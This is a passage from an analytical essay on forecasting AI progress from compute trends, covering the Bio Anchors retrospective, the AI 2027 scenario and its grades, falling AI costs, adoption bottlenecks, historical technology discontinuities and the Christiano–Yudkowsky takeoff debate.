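| Brain, delay of minutes | 10³⁰ | 2038 | 2027 |
| Brain, delay of hours | 10³³ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Brain, delay of years | 10³⁶ | 2053 | 2033 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴⁵ | 2075 | 2041 |

At the slower growth rate, the three brain-based estimates span 15 years and the full range spans more than 50. At the faster rate, the three estimates span 6 years and the full range spans 20. Uncertainty about the compute requirement therefore mattered much more at the growth rate forecasters expected than at the one that occurred.

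The childhood estimate has already failed, since GPT-4 used about 20 times the estimated compute in 2023 without transforming the economy. The brain-based estimates remain untested. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. After adjusting for five years of algorithmic gains at 3× a year, that is equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, still about a tenth of the lowest brain-based estimate.

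So far, Yudkowsky has been right about the direction of the error but mostly wrong about its cause. Developers have reached today's capabilities by scaling up deep learning, as Cotra's model assumed, and no entirely different method has replaced it. Reasoning models are the best candidate for the kind of change he expected. Their effect is too small to count, according to the retrospective, but *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes them as exactly what he predicted. They did change the rate of progress, and Cotra's model had no term for the run-time compute they use.

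### What the inputs got wrong

Cotra and Davidson forecast the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, according to the retrospective, but they left out longer training runs. Their largest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3×. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model, and her estimate of it relied mainly on one study. In that study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark faster than they could improve general ability. Later research found that progress is faster on harder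 tasks, and that the measured rate varies about tenfold with difficulty.

The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra for using fixed rates of improvement in prices and algorithms instead of ranges. As a result, her distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

Other forecasters would not have improved most of Cotra's inputs. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. Three of its questions matched Cotra's inputs for chip prices, spending on the largest run and algorithmic progress. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. With those inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative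 AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with 46% by 2050 under Cotra's own inputs. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had shown some of the tournament forecasts to be wrong, even though participants made them two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

Forecasters in the same tournament disagreed widely about economic growth even though they agreed about compute. The superforecasters' median probability of annual growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, while the experts' was 19%. Growth of 15% is only about half the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 60% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable, so nearly all of their skepticism was about what that compute would lead to.

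### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI that automates its programming and then its research. The team based the dates partly on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute and added a speed-up from AI systems that help with research. The model did not use the human brain as a reference point.

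*AI 2027* drew wide attention as a prediction for 2027, but 2027 was its writers' most likely year, not their median. Scott Alexander, a co-author whose own median was later, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

AI 2027's writers have twice compared the pace of real progress with the pace in their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the move from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff shifted it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

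In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The writers commented on the website Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had moved ahead of the scenario. The qualitative predictions were more mixed. The leading American companies were closer together than the scenario assumed, and China had not consolidated its AI projects. Among the measured predictions, the one for public interest in AI was the furthest off, although the writers suspect they chose a poor survey to track it.

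Forecasters have some freedom when they grade their own forecasts. For example, the score for how much AI speeds up research was low largely because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. Combining the February grades differently raised the estimated overall pace from about 65% to as much as 84%. The grades are therefore evidence that events followed the scenario's general path more slowly than described, but they don't support a precise percentage.

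### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario, replaced its forecasting model with the AI Futures Model. The new model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates the two components of effective compute, training compute and algorithmic progress. It bases training compute on projected company budgets, and algorithmic progress on programming labor, experimental compute, and research taste. As AI systems improve, they add to the labor and the taste, which can speed up progress further. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down. The model runs thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

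One of the methods that the team added in August 2026 for estimating the compute requirement uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the uplift above 1× doubles at a steady rate:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20×. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The 3.6-month doubling time suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys would move the date to late 2027. This simple version leaves out compute, while the full model uses the uplift estimates to work out the compute requirement and then projects compute and research forward to find the date.

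Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027. The other two forecasters in the August update were slower and much less certain:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
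| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. The team moved its dates after seeing new evidence about what AI could do, not new information about compute. Halstead noted in August that the projections of compute and staffing had not been updated since December.

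Its next revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7×, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the team had judged the scenario too fast.

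The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who then expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

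Several simple extrapolations support the new date, giving results from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7× speed-up, the median was February 2027. That result deserves less weight because those simulations are a small, unusually fast subset from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. The team could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong.

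The 1.7× speed-up is also uncertain. METR's two central figures imply about the same value if AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a log scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. With a total acceleration of 1.3×, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2×.

### Errors in compute and errors in what it implies

Crox's revision of Davidson's model separates the two kinds of error most clearly. The original model predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. Crox changed the growth rate of effective compute and the amount required for full automation, at first one at a time:

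| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower compute requirement moved the date by eight years, compared with about five and a half for faster growth. Crox's date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The retrospective on Cotra's report attributes that date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but on their own those figures moved the model only from 2040 to late 2034, about halfway to 2030. The new requirement was also much harder to measure. Crox estimated that AI systems from 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times as much effective compute. This reduced the requirement from 10³⁶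 to 2×10³² FLOP. Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to support with data.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision shows a similar pattern in the opposite direction, moving the date of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research, partly because the earlier model left out diminishing returns. Including experimental compute as a limit on progress added another year, and changes to estimates such as the growth of time horizons added one more. Slower projected growth in compute and staff explained only about one year.

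The grades for *AI 2027* also suggest that compute was easier to forecast than its consequences. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raised the estimated pace of progress from about 65% to 75–84% of the forecast pace, which suggests that the compute predictions were more accurate than most of the others.

Compute forecasts can still fail badly when they extend a short period of unusually fast growth, as with OpenAI's 2018 trend. Cotra's estimate of the 2020 price of compute was off by nearly 10×, but at the 2.5× annual growth Davidson later assumed, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by only about two and a half years.

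Forecasts based directly on capabilities rather than compute have also been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. She had assumed two doublings a year, based on seven years of data, although time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2025. Extending the 2025 rate would have given 54 hours.

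## From capability to social and economic effects

An AI system changes jobs, businesses or science only once people use it, and price strongly affects whether they do. Few firms would pay $20,000 for a week's legal research from an AI model, but most would try it at $2. Falling cost is the strongest and best-measured link between compute and social effects.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

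Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% each quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year. By their comparison, the price of a fixed AI ability has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the price of compute.

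In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

The price fell faster than average in that example because the ability was new. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls about 75× a year at first but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the test, with prices falling 16–19× a year for mathematics and 7–10× for game-based puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall more slowly, by 5× to 10× a year.

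Prices can also fall faster than costs. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that a shrinking premium does not make a model cheaper to run. Investors may be covering some of the developers' losses, in which case part of the price decline depends on a subsidy that could end.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by projecting the cost of the computation instead of its price. They multiply a 1.5× annual gain from better chips by a gain of about 3× from more efficient ways of running a finished model. This gives 4.5× a year, but they use 4× to be cautious. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

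| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | $1 billion workload after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | better chips alone | $132 million | $17 million |
| 4× | Genewein and colleagues | $977,000 | $954 |
| 4.7× | price of a two-year-old ability | $436,000 | $190 |
| 13× | average fall in price | $2,700 | under 1 cent |

The last row is not a realistic ten-year forecast because it assumes a constant rate, and Roodman and Bye found that the rate slows as an ability ages. The first row matters most for compute-based forecasting. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips account for only about a quarter of the 4.5× annual fall and about a sixth of the 13× fall in price. A forecaster who projected only the price-performance of chips would expect the workload to cost $17 million in ten years, about 18,000 times Genewein and colleagues' figure.

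Genewein and colleagues' projection does not require AI to gain new abilities. It also leaves out growth in investment, so it would hold even if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips. The workloads they have in mind already exist. AI rewrote Bun, a 500,000-line program, in another programming language in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. If such work becomes a cheap commodity, offices could automate a great deal with today's abilities, a process the researchers call "cognitive industrialization." They think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the trend lasts only five more years.

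Cheap models also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The projection would be too optimistic if most useful work needs much larger models. Competition can also cancel the savings. If attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both get cheaper AI, each may have to buy far more of it to keep up.

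### What a finished task costs

The price of running a model is only part of the cost of getting work done. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that open-ended work also needs retries, supporting software and a person who approves the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. If a person checks every attempt, then

cost per accepted result = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ share of attempts accepted

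Suppose a model costs $50 per attempt, checking costs another $50, and the reviewer accepts half the attempts. Each accepted result then costs $200. If the model's price falls 13-fold in a year, the cost per accepted result drops to about $108. A second 13-fold fall brings it to about $101, so a 169-fold drop in the model's price only roughly halves the cost of an accepted result. Raising the acceptance rate from half to 100% would then halve that cost again, while cheaper computation would barely reduce it.

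Falling model prices reduce the cost of finished work most where checking is cheap. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests for very little, so the cost of finished work in those fields can fall nearly as fast as the price of the model. The cost of a business plan or a research design falls more slowly because a person has to judge it, and human time does not get 13 times cheaper each year.

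### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where results are easy to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The release included complete proofs for 42% of the 372 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

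Each result took about as much compute as three hours of OpenAI's ordinary paid service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. This excludes the problems the model failed to solve. If each of those cost as much, the cost per result would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. Both estimates are small compared with the salary of a mathematician who might spend a year on one such problem.

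The wider pace of discovery rose just as sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any one of those years was four.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem sooner than experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 after 88 hours of work, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

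So far, the results have changed little outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372, though he has "no doubt" that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and that working out exactly what they achieve will probably take years. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, warned in a letter that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

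### Work that people have to judge

AI does much worse on open-ended tasks, where success is hard to define, than on tasks that are easy to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes this gap as a "growing chasm".

Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In this study, AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

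Both agents used less than half of their budgets, so they did not fail for lack of money. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized their methods, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second test on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. The main agent also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of these newer models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

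Companies' own data support the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizon implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration, because the company has not published comparable figures.

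These findings are compatible with METR's judgment that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. An assistant that does the engineering can greatly speed up a research team while people still choose the questions and decide when an answer is good enough.

### Adoption and its bottlenecks

Even an AI that does a job well has to fit into an organization. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did. They accept that such technologies transformed society. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will control how fast AI spreads, and that its use in high-stakes work will lag decades behind what it can do.

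One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and collecting the evidence that would reassure them takes years, however cheap computation becomes.

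Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they expect human and organizational change to determine how soon it affects society and the economy. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to ask whether trials can be made faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

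A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 1 − *a* of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

If AI does half the work on a project instantly, the project finishes twice as fast. At 90% the speed-up is 10×, and at 99% it is 100×. For a drug that would take 12 years to develop, seven of them in trials, instant discovery would save five years and make development only 1.7 times as fast. More compute cannot improve on that unless it also shortens the trials.

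People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly reply that AI will shorten the trials too, or that its owners will pay to get around them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that digital research will probably have advanced further than physical research by 2030, and that this imbalance will create strong incentives and extra resources to remove the physical bottlenecks. Some heads of AI companies go much further and expect AI to produce a century of progress in a few years.

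Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model published in 2025, turns this view into equations that start from compute. In the model, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Growth speeds up as the loop repeats. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues relies on similar feedback.

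Narayanan and Kapoor in effect object to the middle of that loop, where a model converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI performs. The model needs a curve for this conversion, and no one has measured that curve across the economy. If employers take ten years to give AI tasks it could already do, the extra output and the investment it pays for also arrive late. The dates such a model produces therefore depend heavily on an assumption about adoption, even though the model starts from compute.

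### Revenue and productivity

AI companies' revenue is the quickest sign that customers find AI useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from under $9 billion when it was announcing its data center projects to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure also rose, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

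Anthropic's and OpenAI's most recent annualized revenues total about $72 billion, still only roughly 0.06% of world output. Revenue can understate the benefits of AI, because customers may gain much more than they pay, and falling prices mean each dollar buys more AI every year. It can also overstate them if firms are paying for experiments they will later drop.

Productivity is harder to measure because people judge it badly. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with AI today. It is still a good reason to doubt surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them,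 including the one in which Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in 2026.

### Dates for broad automation

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will automate most office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects most of its panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2047. These dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median expert's date is roughly 2057. The experts give a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

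The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are about 20 years earlier than the AGI survey's. The survey's milestone is harder in some ways, because the system must be on sale, meet a cost limit and convince most of the panel. Lifland and colleagues ask only when AI could do the work, and assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. Those differences might explain several years of the gap, but most of it reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

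The experts' past forecasting errors favor shorter timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have worked well. These forecasts were about AI's abilities, so their accuracy is little guide to how quickly firms will use them.

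Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the question of how fast AI will progress from how that progress would affect the economy. They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI completes years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Under it, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%.

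That would be the lowest share in more than five decades, but a modest change for an economy with AI that capable. The growth forecasts were modest too. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year even with rapid progress, and the moderate scenario added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth about ten times faster than today's. Most respondents therefore doubted the last step of the argument, from capability to economic effects, even when told to assume the earlier ones.

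Forecasts of employment are similarly restrained. In April, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) published predictions from Metaculus that AI would reduce US employment by 1.9% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2035, while government projections showed 3.1% growth over the decade. The forecasters expected new graduates to fare worse, with their unemployment rate more than doubling to 12% by 2035.

| Source | Forecast | Date |
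|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI fully automates most tasks done at a computer | by August 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | AI has cut US employment by 3.4% | 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

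### What a compute trend can date

A compute trend is most reliable for forecasting the effects of building the hardware itself, such as electricity demand and the memory shortage that is raising phone prices. Companies cause these effects by buying chips, whether or not the resulting AI is useful.

It can also help to date when an existing ability becomes cheap enough to compete with people. If AI can already do a task to the required standard, then

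years until AI is as cheap = log(AI's cost now ÷ cost of a worker) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If AI's cost falls 4× a year, a task that now costs $1,000 with AI and $50 with a worker would cost the same with either in about 2.2 years. At 13× a year, this would take 1.2 years, and with better chips alone, which lower the cost 1.5× a year, it would take 7.4 years. The forecast works best for tasks that a computer can check, because human review limits how far the cost can fall.

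It is harder to forecast when new abilities will arrive, as the mathematics results showed, because how much compute they need is usually unknown until a model succeeds. Forecasting when they will affect employment, productivity and health is harder still, because those effects also depend on how long trials take, how quickly managers reorganize work and what regulators allow. Cheaper chips don't automatically speed up any of these. A forecaster can estimate the delays from the history of similar technologies and current adoption data, then add them to the date when the ability becomes affordable.

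## How to forecast when the growth rate may change

Forecasters can't know in advance when a growth rate will change, but they can estimate how often growth rates change, list the ways this one might, and assign each a probability. The history of other technologies is a natural place to start.

### How often technologies leave their trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the historical record for sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measures each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If the next record is 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the old trend. It took five, so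 the progress arrived 95 years early.

The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and classed jumps of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

| | All jumps of 10+ years | Large (100+ years) | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
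| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

The ten events in the last column include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

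A typical technology is less likely to jump than these percentages suggest, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound, although they studied some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once per thousand years of data, or about a 1% chance per decade. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years' progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

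The main weakness of these numbers for AI forecasting is that they measure jumps in years of progress. If effective compute grows 15× a year, ten years of progress is a gain of nearly 600 billion-fold, so almost no advance could count as a ten-year jump. A tenfold gain overnight would astonish any AI developer, but it equals only about ten months of progress. The study's finding that ten-year jumps are uncommon is therefore little reason to think ten-month jumps are too.

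The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve researchers expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

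She also found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should raise their estimate of the chance that faster growth will follow, rather than assume that the old rate will resume from a higher level.

Grace also found that a smooth trend can cause a jump in a different measure when it crosses a threshold. Airplanes became faster year by year, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 a modified bomber made the crossing about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles, because rockets were gaining speed faster than airplanes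 and a rocket has to fly very fast to cross an ocean at all. A forecaster who tracked only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have missed both jumps.

### The dispute over whether AI will jump

Researchers have argued for years over whether AI progress will depart from its past trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky resumed it in 2021 with Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

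Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. He argues that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be changing the economy. He thinks big jumps happen mostly where few people are working. Once a field attracts heavy spending, competitors quickly find the easy gains and progress comes in small steps. He accepted that DeepMind's programs had put computer Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, but thought this was possible because so few people had worked on Go before.

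AI Impacts' data partly support him. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Most people in a field are often trying to improve something other than a single feature, so one ambitious project can push a feature far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth effects. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them was a slightly slower airplane. He thinks anyone can find a smooth graph after the event. He also expects regulators and institutions to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so economic growth could look ordinary until a system is powerful enough to get around them.

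In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the disagreement is instead about whether most improvement will come from existing kinds of AI moving up their current curves or from new kinds on much steeper ones. This version of the disagreement matters most for compute-based forecasting, because the relationship between compute and ability could be different for a new kind of system.

To make the argument testable, Christiano proposed a definition, quoted by AI Impacts, under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky said a four-year doubling was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, so it would be evidence against Yudkowsky's. Christiano said it would seriously weaken his view if a clever idea in a little-studied area produced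 a major AI application.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought their views fit the present world, so they struggled to find nearer events on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

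AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won, the ratio would have favored Christiano only slightly, by 92% to 84%. Christiano had said that an early medal would be weak evidence about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, because forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate for AI in mathematics contests and the field had attracted little investment.

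Later evidence is mixed. Through September 2026, the best public score on Epoch AI's capability index rose in a nearly straight line, as Christiano would expect. The burst of mathematical proofs that followed looks more like a jump, though a smoothly improving system could produce such a burst if many open problems came within its ability at about the same time. The economic test will support Yudkowsky's view if AI transforms the economy soon. If world output first doubled within a single year by 2030, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to be under way already. That would take growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly.

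Neither position justifies a forecast with a single growth rate. Even Christiano, who argued for smooth progress, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance.

### Projecting each input separately

Forecasters can allow for a slowdown by projecting spending, chip prices and algorithms separately, each with its own limit. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 model of when developers could train transformative AI, which it defined as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. The model, like Cotra's, multiplies the three inputs and compares the result with an estimated compute requirement.

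For spending, the limit is the largest share of world output that anyone would put into one training run. Epoch AI's range for this share runs from 0.0137% to 1.46%, or from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion on the model's figure for world output. To slow growth gradually near the limit, Epoch AI used the formula

capped value = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the value that the trend alone would give and l is the limit. When v is small compared with l, the cap has almost no effect. When the trend reaches the limit, the capped value is 63% of it, and when the trend reaches three times the limit, the capped value is 95% of it. The forecaster therefore never has to guess the year of a slowdown, because it follows from the growth rate and the limit.

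Projecting each input separately also shows which one causes a slowdown. But the method usually treats the inputs as independent, and they may not be. If researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, a shortage of money slows algorithmic progress as well as chip purchases. The limits assumed for each input are also guesses. Epoch AI called its range for spending tentative and took its limit on algorithmic progress from a poll of its own staff.

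The growth rates can also go out of date quickly. In October 2023, within months of releasing the model, Epoch AI raised its range for growth in spending, which had been 34% to 91% a year. It had based the old range on only the largest training runs, but decided that all significant runs were a better guide.

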